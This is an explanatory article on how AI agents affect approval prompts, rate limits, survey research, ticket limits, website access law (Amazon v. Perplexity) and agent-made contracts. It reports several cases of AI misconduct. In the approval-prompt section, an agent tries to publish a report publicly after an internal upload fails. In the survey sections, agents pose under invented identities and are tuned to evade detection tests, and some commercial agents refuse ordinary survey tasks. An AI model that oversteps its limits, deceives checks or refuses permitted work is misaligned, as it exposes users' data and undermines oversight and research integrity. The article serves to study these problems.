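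Even attentive users can't always judge what they're approving, because many prompts give too little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them and uninformative prompts in 31.

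### When prompts still work

All this counts against asking people to approve everything, but asking them occasionally may still work. Kaptein and colleagues consider human approval powerful when a system requests it selectively and shows the reviewer the relevant context. Claude Code's own figures give this some support. Users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval. People evidently read the plans, although a rejection may mean only that the developer wanted a different design.

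Prompting users less often is probably not enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so what the prompt shows must matter too. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends telling users whether they could undo an action. Users can decide whether to approve "Permanently delete 4,100 messages", but they may not be able to judge a line of code.

Web developers are starting to build prompts of this kind. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a site offer functions such as search or checkout directly to agents. According to minutes from a W3C (2025) group working on it, destructive actions will probably always need some form of user consent, and the group was discussing how to avoid asking twice. In the version that Chrome for Developers (2026) describes, a site can request a confirmation dialog for a sensitive action such as a purchase. The dialog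 goes to the principal, whereas the agent can press an ordinary button on the page. Sites might overuse this feature, and one participant in the earlier W3C discussion expected a bad outcome from any signal that lets a site summon the user.

Anthropic has made automated review the default for most individual users but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Refusing a single command may not be enough, because agents often look for another way to complete the task. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. Refusing the first upload would not have ruled out the second, so a useful prompt has to ask about the result, which here means who will be able to read the report.

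## What happens to limits and counts per person when one person can run many agents?

Some systems rely on counting people. A ticket seller allows four seats per buyer, a website slows down any account that sends too many requests, and a polling company reports a thousand completed questionnaires as the views of a thousand people. These systems actually count accounts, internet addresses or submitted forms, so their totals match the number of people only if each person has roughly one of whatever is counted.

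### How a rate limit works

Websites often enforce rate limits with a rule called the *token bucket*. The server keeps an imaginary bucket for each account, holding at most b tokens. Every request uses one token, and the server adds r tokens per second until the bucket is full again. When the bucket is empty, the server refuses requests until another token arrives. In t seconds, an account can therefore make at most this many requests:

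maximum requests = b + rt

With b = 10 and r = 1 per second, a visitor can make ten requests at once and then one more every second, for a total of 10 + 60 = 70 in the first minute. That is more than most people need. Someone with a hundred accounts has a hundred buckets and can make 7,000 requests in the same minute, although every account stays within the limit.

A stricter limit doesn't solve this. To hold a hundred accounts to a combined 70 requests a minute, the site would have to limit each one to 0.7, and an ordinary customer would wait almost a minute and a half for every page. Per-account limits used to restrain people because hardly anyone would keep a hundred accounts busy by hand, but agents remove much of that work.

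### Many customers behind one address

Now suppose that a hundred customers use the same agent service, which reaches the site from a single internet address. If the site keeps one bucket per address, the customers share 70 requests a minute, so each again gets 0.7. The site's operator sees what looks like one extremely busy visitor and may block the address, which would turn away all hundred customers.

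Websites had trouble applying limits per person before agents existed. *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021), a post by Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, explains that many people can share an internet address, although businesses had long treated each address as belonging to one person, like a mobile phone number. The older numbering system, which most traffic still used, has fewer addresses than there are devices, so an internet provider may put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. Cloudflare had identified about 500,000 shared addresses and planned to raise their rate limit only slightly, so that it would still have some effect.

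One sign of a shared IP address was the number of different browsers sending requests from it. That makes sense for a block of flats, whose residents own a mix of phones and laptops. An agent service may run thousands of identical browsers in a data centre, so counting different browsers would probably miss most of its customers.

Cloudflare returned to the subject on 5 November 2026 with *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)*, which is mainly about agents that run on a company's computers instead of the user's own, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. It lists 14 problems that these agents cause for websites. According to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, the website bears the cost of nearly all of them. The problems include disputed purchases and articles that an agent reads without anyone seeing the advertisements. Most of them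 arise because the website deals with the agent and loses direct information about the person who sent it.

Sites could once block intermediaries of this kind, such as VPNs, and ask visitors to turn them off. Cloudflare argues that blocking will no longer be practical when most traffic comes from agents, though it gives no figure for their current share or date for the change. It adds that website operators plan capacity around human limits, while agents work around the clock and "put up with friction no person would".

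Cloudflare's immediate answer to the shared-agent problem is the Hashed User ID. When a customer logs in to a site, whether directly or through an agent, Cloudflare turns the username into a code that hides the name. The site's operator can see which codes account for the most activity and block a single user whose behaviour looks suspicious. In the example above, the operator could block one abusive customer without blocking the other ninety-nine. Sites have to switch the feature on, and it can't distinguish between visitors who never log in.

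The Hashed User ID reduces wrong refusals but does little to limit a person with a hundred accounts, since each username produces a different code. The codes also differ between sites, which protects privacy by preventing anyone from using them to track a customer across sites, but also lets someone blocked by one site start afresh on another.

In the longer term, Cloudflare wants agents to use open standards to prove who they are and whom they work for. It has announced a coalition to bring this work to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the members. Cloudflare sells the controls it recommends, and its customers are the websites that it says are paying for the problem.

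### Protecting the server

Some rate limits exist mainly to keep a server from overloading. Cloudflare reports in *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) that automated requests made up more than half of the traffic to sites on its network by September 2026. Much of the load comes from crawlers, programs that fetch pages in bulk for search engines and AI companies.

PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports the owner's measurements of traffic to a 1.5-million-page database of charitable donors. In one week in August, bots loaded 214 pages for every page a person loaded. On the worst day, Chinese bots sent 3.6 million requests, an average of about 42 per second. Amazon's AI search crawler was reading 117,000 pages a day and had never sent the site a visitor. These figures come from one site owner, and a site with so many pages gives crawlers an unusual amount to collect.

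Crawlers also put more load on a website's main server than the same number of requests from people would. Websites keep copies of popular pages in a *cache*, which can answer requests without using the main server. People tend to want the same few pages, so the cache handles much of their traffic, but crawlers request all the other pages too. PPC Land describes an analysis by Cloudflare and the Swiss university ETH Zurich, which found that adding AI crawlers clearly lowered the share of requests that the cache could answer. On Wikipedia, pages that people rarely opened now receive far more requests. An agent refining a search may also request the same material several times, and Cloudflare complains in *Building an open Agentic Internet* of bots fetching pages that haven't changed since their last visit.

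A site can protect its server without knowing who its visitors are. If all visitors draw on one shared bucket, total requests stay below b + rt whether they come from one program or a million people. But automation does affect who gets the capacity. If PatronView served visitors in order of arrival up to a fixed total, and requests from people and bots had the same chance of getting through, people would receive less than 0.5% of the pages.

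Charging for each request would also work without proof of identity, since someone with a hundred accounts would still pay for every request. Cloudflare offers sites tools for charging automated visitors. But a site that wants to charge programs and stay free for people still has to tell them apart. PatronView's owner tried CAPTCHAs, and visitors solved only 0.24% of them. The owner says the bots don't try, although some of the visitors who gave up may have been people.

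### Ticket limits and the BOTS Act

Automated buying changes who gets a stadium's seats, but not how many it can sell. A seller that wants to spread tickets among fans at the posted price needs a limit per buyer, and to enforce that limit it needs evidence that different accounts belong to different people.

The US Congress tried to support these limits with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016, which makes it illegal to get around a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, did not bring its first cases until 2021. Three ticket brokers that had bought more than 150,000 tickets agreed to pay a total of $3.7 million, according to Robertson's *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*. That comes to less than $25 a ticket, which a broker might recover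 from the resale price. The chance of having to pay was also small, so by Surden's formula for deterrence, the Act can't have deterred many people in its early years.

In August 2025 the FTC sued another broker, Key Investment Group. The National Consumers League welcomed the suit but noted that it was only the second time the agency had enforced the Act in nearly a decade. Enforcement has since become more frequent. An executive order of March 2025 had told the FTC to make the Act a priority, and in September 2025 the agency sued Ticketmaster itself, partly under the same law, according to Claims Journal (2025). Elite Events, a Georgia broker, will pay $300,000 to settle allegations that it used automated software and fake accounts, according to Interspace Music's *Ticket Broker Elite Events Settles FTC BOTS Act Allegations for $300,000*. In March 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection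 bureau again named ticketing as an agency priority, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Enforcement Priorities for Consumer Protection in 2026* (2026).

The Key Investment Group case shows how little a limit per account may achieve. The FTC alleges that the company and its associates obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts and bought at least 107,265 tickets in fourteen months. The US District Court for the District of Maryland's opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026) gives two examples from the complaint. The defendants allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for a Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six. Six tickets per account would be 294, so it's possible that no account exceeded the limit. For a Bruce Springsteen concert with a limit of four, they allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets. Four tickets per account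 would be only 1,108, so some accounts must also have exceeded the limit.

The defendants say the BOTS Act doesn't apply to them because they used no bots. On 29 April 2026 the court refused to dismiss the case. The Act applies to "any person" who gets around the security measures, and its text never mentions bots. The court added that bots, the people who program them, and a group of people working together could all cause the same harm. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who drafted the law, and Senator Ben Ray Luján told the court in a brief that bots had been a significant concern, but that the root problem was ticket scalpers who cheated.

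The court has not yet decided whether the defendants broke the law or whether, as they argue, Ticketmaster condoned or encouraged their purchases. But if other courts read the Act the same way, someone who uses a hundred agents to get around a ticket limit would probably have no better defence than someone who hires a hundred people. The FTC would still have to discover that one buyer was behind the hundred accounts.

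### Counting people through surveys

Some organisations use counts as evidence of what people have seen or what they think. Advertisers, for instance, pay to reach people. When an agent loads a page, the site may report a view even though no person saw the page, or it may supply the article and earn nothing. Rijo reports that Cloudflare now lets its customers block some agents only on pages with advertisements.

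In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood published an experiment with an AI agent that completed online surveys from start to finish. In 6,000 trials it passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions that researchers include to catch careless respondents, according to CloudResearch, a company that supplies survey participants. The agent kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers, and wrote more simply when the identity had less education. In his abstract, which appears in DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume "that a coherent response is a human response".

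Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected on a survey platform. Companies such as Prolific keep a history for each respondent, check their devices, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Westwood's agent faced none of these checks. Rothschild and colleagues also criticise Westwood for withholding his code, which prevents others from checking the result. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

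Prolific funded a study that looked for AI responses on thirteen real platforms. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve of them contained text that a person probably hadn't written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The rate was about 16% on the other platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. The researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because the suspicious answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders examine its detection tool.

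Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) published a more open test in October, in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey, with twelve tests for AI, to agents, to users of seven platforms, and to 211 people they met in person. More than 16% of the in-person group failed some of the tests, which made those tests useless for detecting AI. Five tests worked well, including checks on typing patterns, instructions in transparent text that only a program would read, and questions that an AI system answers suspiciously well. The table gives the share of each group that failed at least one of the five.

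| Respondents | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| CloudResearch Standard/MTurk | 100 | 41.0% |

These percentages don't measure how many respondents were AI agents, because people answering at home may also paste text or look things up, which the in-person group had less opportunity to do. But the differences between platforms are large enough to matter, and both studies found that suspicious answers were most common on MTurk, which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

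Suspicious responses can also change a survey's findings. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among MTurk respondents and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed responses that failed a test, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant.

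The five tests check for ways in which AI behaves differently from people, so unlike CAPTCHA puzzles they don't depend on AI being worse at anything. But they work best when they are secret. Experts who designed agents without seeing the survey got none past the tests. Another designer, who could practise on the tests, produced an agent that was never caught, although it skipped one of the five. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

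On those figures, nobody would make money by using that agent to fill in surveys. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that few such agents are in use. But the calculation applies only to people who want the payment. A company or campaign that wanted to influence a poll might accept losing $5.23 on each response. Running an agent will also probably become cheaper.

Commercial agents don't always take surveys when told to. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran three of them on surveys 270 times, and some refused, saying that surveys ask for personal opinions. On one survey, Perplexity's agent finished only seven of thirty attempts, and it always chose the answer saying that it couldn't guarantee not to use AI. Other agents identified themselves inconsistently, so researchers can't rely on asking respondents about AI use.

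### Proof that respondents are different people

Survey fraud predates AI. Before the recent papers, the survey researcher Litman investigated responses that seemed to come from bots and found that many came from people abroad who knew little English and wanted the payment. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that he also found people buying and selling MTurk worker identities. A perfect test for telling people from programs would have admitted all of these people. Like the ticket seller, the survey company needs to know whether two accounts belong to the same person.

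Managed platforms provide some evidence about this because they enrol their members and monitor them over time. Zhang and colleagues found that enrolment procedures on platforms with low failure rates, such as Prolific, seemed to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. Open surveys lack this protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers launched in September 2025 and promoted through clinics, professional organisations and social media. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

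Even if each account belongs to a different person, that person may not have written the answers. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a survey of about 1,200 Prolific members, 73% said they never used AI for work on the platform, and the rest said they used it only for minor wording changes. These are self-reports from people whose income may depend on the answer. Many were willing to join a panel where AI helped them respond, especially if the data wasn't sensitive, the AI had little autonomy and the pay was good. Such a panel could still count people accurately if each member had only one account, but it would reveal less about what they thought without AI's help.

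A public consultation usually resembles the podiatry survey more than a managed panel. Anyone may fill in the government department's form, and names and email addresses may be the only evidence that two comments came from different people. Requiring identity documents would make the count more reliable but could discourage people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, so some researchers favour credentials that prove someone is a distinct person without revealing who they are. A thousand copies of one argument may badly mislead officials if they are counting supporters, but not if they are looking for reasons they hadn't considered.

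## May a website refuse an agent that a customer has sent?

Some website owners don't want AI agents on their sites, even when a paying customer sent them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over this in November 2025, and a US appeals court then decided, for the first time, who "accesses" a website when an agent shops there. The court ruled against Amazon but left site owners several ways to refuse agents.

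### How a site refuses a program

The oldest way for a website's owner to refuse programs is to ask them to stay away, using a text file called *robots.txt* that names the programs and lists the pages they should not visit. The practice dates from the mid-1990s, when websites were slow and expensive to run and bots often scanned whole sites to copy them for search engines, as Allyn (2024) recounts in *Artificial intelligence web crawlers are running amok*.

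Nothing forces a program to obey the file. In November 2025 Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its own file, but they could ignore the change because it wasn't legally binding, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*. One of them, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question (Modern Retail, 2025). Amazon was therefore refusing visits that people had requested, as well as bulk copying.

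Robots.txt also depends on programs identifying themselves. A program is supposed to send a *user-agent string*, a short label, with each request, and a site owner can list only the labels they know. According to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026), Amazon couldn't use robots.txt against Meta's assistant, Muse, because Muse had no label to list.

A site can also refuse to serve the page. In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, OpenAI's agent got an error page on every attempt at Amazon but had no trouble shopping and checking out at PetSmart. Individuals block agents too. In *You appear to be an AI crawler or using an AI agent*, Siebenmann (2026) tells visitors that the site blocks all agents "whether or not there is a human being behind them". The filter relies on user-agent strings and sometimes misidentifies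 people, so Siebenmann invites anyone blocked by mistake to get in touch.

If a program gets in anyway, the owner can sue. A site's terms of service are a contract with its customers and may forbid them to use an agent. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute, also applies to people who never agreed to any terms. An owner who sues under the CFAA must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded their authorisation, and obtained information. The owner must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The same conduct can also be prosecuted as a crime.

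### Computer-access law before AI agents

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held Power Ventures liable under the CFAA even though its customers had given it permission. Power Ventures ran a website where people could see their contacts from several social networks on one page. As part of a promotion, it caused messages to be sent to its users' friends through Facebook. It carried on after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop.

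Courts have since read the Act more narrowly, as the law firm Ropes & Gray describes. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person who is allowed to see certain information doesn't exceed their authorised access by looking at it for an improper purpose. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that copying data from public pages isn't access "without authorization". But the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and using fake profiles, and the case ended with an agreed judgment of $500,000 against hiQ and a permanent injunction. A company could therefore win on anti-hacking law and still have to stop because of a contract.

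### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Perplexity released a web browser, Comet, in 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, like Google Chrome, and includes an optional agent, the Assistant, which can shop on websites for the user. About a year before the lawsuit, Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using agents on its site. Perplexity agreed but started again with Comet, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

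Judge Milan Smith (2026) recounts in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and repeated this afterwards. Perplexity chose not to send a user-agent string that would have identified the Assistant and let Amazon block it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the Assistant.

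Amazon sued under the CFAA and a similar California statute, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would keep the Assistant out while the case continued. The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, thought the question was close but granted the order on 9 March 2026. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon easily met the $5,000 threshold because its staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet.

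The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The court heard the appeal in June. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Judge Eric Tung said at the hearing, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia. He suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers.

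Perplexity compared its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the shop's website. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the court read that as covering people but not software. Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person", no matter how sophisticated it had become. The court therefore had to decide whether the customer or Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

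The court traced the data to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. The browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Following *Van Buren*, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and concluded that the customer had entered Amazon's with the Assistant's help.

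Earlier cases gave the court little guidance. In *Power Ventures*, the court had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook's computers. In a 2022 case, a trial court had declined to hold the company BrandTotal liable for a browser extension that recorded what Facebook sent to users, but that extension was passive, unlike the Assistant. The Ninth Circuit also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. Smith worried that under Amazon's reading, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping Perplexity commit a crime.

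The court also thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Amazon's witnesses warned that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but the court found this concern too abstract. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert cited involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's.

### What the ruling leaves open

The word "whoever" can't have decided the case by itself, because the definition the court cited includes companies, and Perplexity is a company. The decision depended on the route the data took, which a post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, also identifies as the key fact. An agent that runs on its developer's computers, as Muse does, may contact a shop's servers directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that such agents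 carry more legal risk. A customer who asked Comet and Muse for the same pair of shoes might notice no difference, yet only Muse's developer might be liable under the anti-hacking law.

The Ninth Circuit also left open whether a customer's permission is enough to authorise an agent's access when the site's owner has refused it. Chesney had decided that it wasn't. The Ninth Circuit didn't reach the question because it found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all.

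Smith listed other limits on the decision. It predicts who is likely to win and isn't a final judgment. It covers only two statutes and the facts before the court, and a developer with more control over its agent might be treated differently. It doesn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. A footnote says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

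Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The August ruling depended heavily on what those servers did, so new evidence about them could change the result.

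### Refusals in autumn 2026

Amazon had begun blocking Muse the evening before. It told customers who sent Muse to the store that an unauthorised agent's continued access broke Amazon's Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined.

Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to store customers' login details, and copies account data. Meta says Muse uses secure storage for whatever users share and can't see their passwords or payment methods.

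Other companies soon did the same. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes The Verge's report that Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets and that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customer accounts for security reasons. Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo are also trying to contain the risks.

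Some companies have made deals instead. Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy let Muse shop on their sites, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents. Yelp's condition suggests that at least some refusals are about price, though probably not the banks'.

Sites also block agents by accident. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* that a site may mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Neely (2026) expects in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* that people will face more tests of whether they are human as a result. It's often hard to tell from outside whether a block is deliberate. Users reported that their agents had stopped working on Cars.com and Amtrak, and The Verge could say only that such companies might be quietly blocking them.

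An accidental block is clearly wrong, since the site would have admitted the agent if it had recognised it. A deliberate block may also be wrong, depending on whether the customer was entitled to send an agent.

### Does an agent inherit its user's access?

Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as the person using it, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*. A customer may look at her own orders and buy what she likes, and on this view Amazon has no right to object if an agent does these things for her. Meta makes the commercial argument that a shop that turns away an agent also turns away the customer who sent it.

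Digital rights groups supported Perplexity in court, but on narrower grounds. EFF argued that users operate the Assistant and that Perplexity itself doesn't access Amazon. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*, joined the American Civil Liberties Union in opposing Amazon's broad reading of the anti-hacking laws. Someone could accept both arguments and still think a shop may refuse agents by other means.

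A customer's permission to use a website may not extend to her agent, because permission often belongs to a particular person. A gym member usually can't send a friend in her place, even though the friend would use the same machines. A shop that gave its customers unlimited browsing may also have assumed that they would get tired and stop, which an agent doesn't do. Bandara and colleagues' proposal for equal access includes rate limits to account for this.

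Amazon argues that a company offering to buy from other businesses should do so openly and respect their decisions on whether to take part. Its spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which have to deal with the restaurants they take orders for. The comparison fits a company that comes between a shop and its customers, but fits a tool on the customer's own computer less well.

According to Cloudflare, website owners also bear most of the costs of agents. SiliconANGLE suggests that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue if people stopped looking at its pages. Perplexity told the court that Amazon was more worried about this than about security, which Amazon denied, according to FindLaw. Amazon has its own shopping assistants, so critics suspect that its rules also protect it from competitors.

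Evidence could settle some of these disagreements, but others are about what each side is entitled to.

| Subject | Question of fact | Question of entitlement |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | How much does a shop lose when agents do the browsing? | May a shop insist that customers see its advertisements? |
| Quality of purchases | Does the agent miss better prices? | May a customer use an agent that shops badly? |
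| Account data | Can the developer read a customer's password? | May a customer share her account with another company? |
| Identification | Did Perplexity change its label to avoid a block? | Must an agent reveal what it is? |

Better evidence would probably narrow the dispute but not end it. If an independent test showed that Muse handled passwords safely and found the lowest prices, Amazon would still lose advertising revenue and might want to refuse it. If the test went badly, some customers would say they were entitled to take the risk.

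Whether agents should have to identify themselves is the hardest question to separate from the rest. Existing technical standards would let agents prove who they are, but a label also makes an agent easy to block, as the dispute over Comet's user-agent string shows. Developers have little reason to label their agents honestly while sites remain free to refuse every labeled agent.

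## Does an agent's click on "I agree" bind anyone?

Amazon told customers that Meta's assistant had broken Amazon's Conditions of Use, which those customers had supposedly accepted themselves. A customer who sends an agent to an unfamiliar shop may let the agent accept the terms too. The shop then has a record of acceptance, although no person on the customer's side has seen the terms.

### Why a click counts as agreement

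Courts judge agreement by what a reasonable seller would have concluded from the buyer's behaviour, because sellers have to rely on what they can observe. Terms therefore normally bind a buyer who presses "I agree" without reading them, provided the seller gave fair notice that there were terms and that pressing the button would accept them.

Clickwrap requires a tick or a click. With *browsewrap*, the site only links to its terms, often at the foot of the page, and treats anyone who uses the site as having accepted them. US courts usually enforce clickwrap but are wary of browsewrap. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to send a customer to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case, because a link on every page didn't show that he knew about the terms. It refused again in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022), where visitors had pressed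 a button, but the notice was in tiny grey type and its links didn't look like links.

These tests concern what a person would notice. An agent that reads a page's code may find tiny grey type as easy to read as a headline, but may never open the linked document because its task doesn't seem to require it.

Courts have already dealt with terms addressed to a program. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used software to look up people who had just registered web addresses so that it could sell them its services. Register.com attached its terms to each lookup result, and Verio argued that they always arrived too late to bind it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, disagreed because Verio kept running lookups though it knew the terms. But people at Verio knew the terms, and an agent's principal may not.

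### US statutes on electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 American model statute, provides for contracts made without human review. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses "independently to initiate an action" or to respond to electronic records, without review by an individual. Under Section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knew what the programs were doing or looked at the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

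According to the official comments, when machines make a contract, "the requisite intention flows from the programming and use of the machine". Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, which can be proved by any kind of evidence. The drafters meant a person's acts to include those done through their electronic agent. The prefatory note adds that programs bind the people who use them.

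The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise bars anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". This condition is somewhat circular, since it doesn't explain when an action is attributable. UETA is similarly limited, as its drafters stated that it is not a general contracting statute, and Section 14 leaves the terms of an automated contract to other law. The statutes therefore remove the objection that no human took part, but leave open the ordinary questions about notice and terms.

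Proskauer finds two weaknesses in the comment about programming and use. The comment seems to assume that the programmer and the user want roughly the same thing, but a developer might design an agent to favour a shop that pays for the preference. The comments also describe a tool as having no "independent volition of its own", which fits a program that reorders printer ink better than an agent that chooses between suppliers. The drafters foresaw more autonomous programs but left it to later law to deal with them.

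Section 10 of UETA also lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent undo the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report it promptly, return what arrived, and not have benefited from it. A typical case is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a website with no confirmation page, so the rule gives shops a reason to show one.

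The rule is a poor fit for errors made by a shopper's own agent. Proskauer gives the example of a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. The agent made that error, not the individual, and the shop probably showed its usual confirmation page, which the agent clicked through. If Section 10 doesn't help, the user has to rely on the general law of mistake.

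### The UN model law and *Quoine v. B2C2*

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It has no legal force until a country enacts it. Like UETA, it prevents a court from rejecting a contract just because no person reviewed an automated system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes those actions to the person who uses the system for contracting, even if the result was unexpected.

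Under the model law, but not UETA, the other party may not rely on an agent's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. An order for 101 two-packs from a household that usually buys two boxes might meet this test. An order for the wrong brand almost certainly wouldn't, because the shop would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

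In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal also considered what one side knew about the other's mistake. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange through a program that set its own prices. The programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case the program lacked market data. In April 2017 a fault at the exchange cut off the data, and the program sold ether at roughly 250 times the market rate. The buyers were customers whose holdings the exchange was automatically selling to cover their debts. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

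Under the law of mistake, a contract may fail if one party knew that the other was making a fundamental error. Because both sides had traded through programs, the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority asked whether B2C2's programmer, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place, had known or should have known that anyone who accepted such a price would be mistaken, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. He had chosen the price as a precaution, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he considered the error obvious.

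The majority's approach depended on the program being deterministic, so that it did exactly what its programmer had written. An AI agent built on a language model has no equivalent programmer. Its developer may have trained the model a year earlier without considering this shop or this buyer, and the user who gave the instruction may not know how the agent interprets it. Lord Mance's question is easier to apply to an agent because a court can answer it without establishing anyone's earlier state of mind.

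### An agent buys a motor

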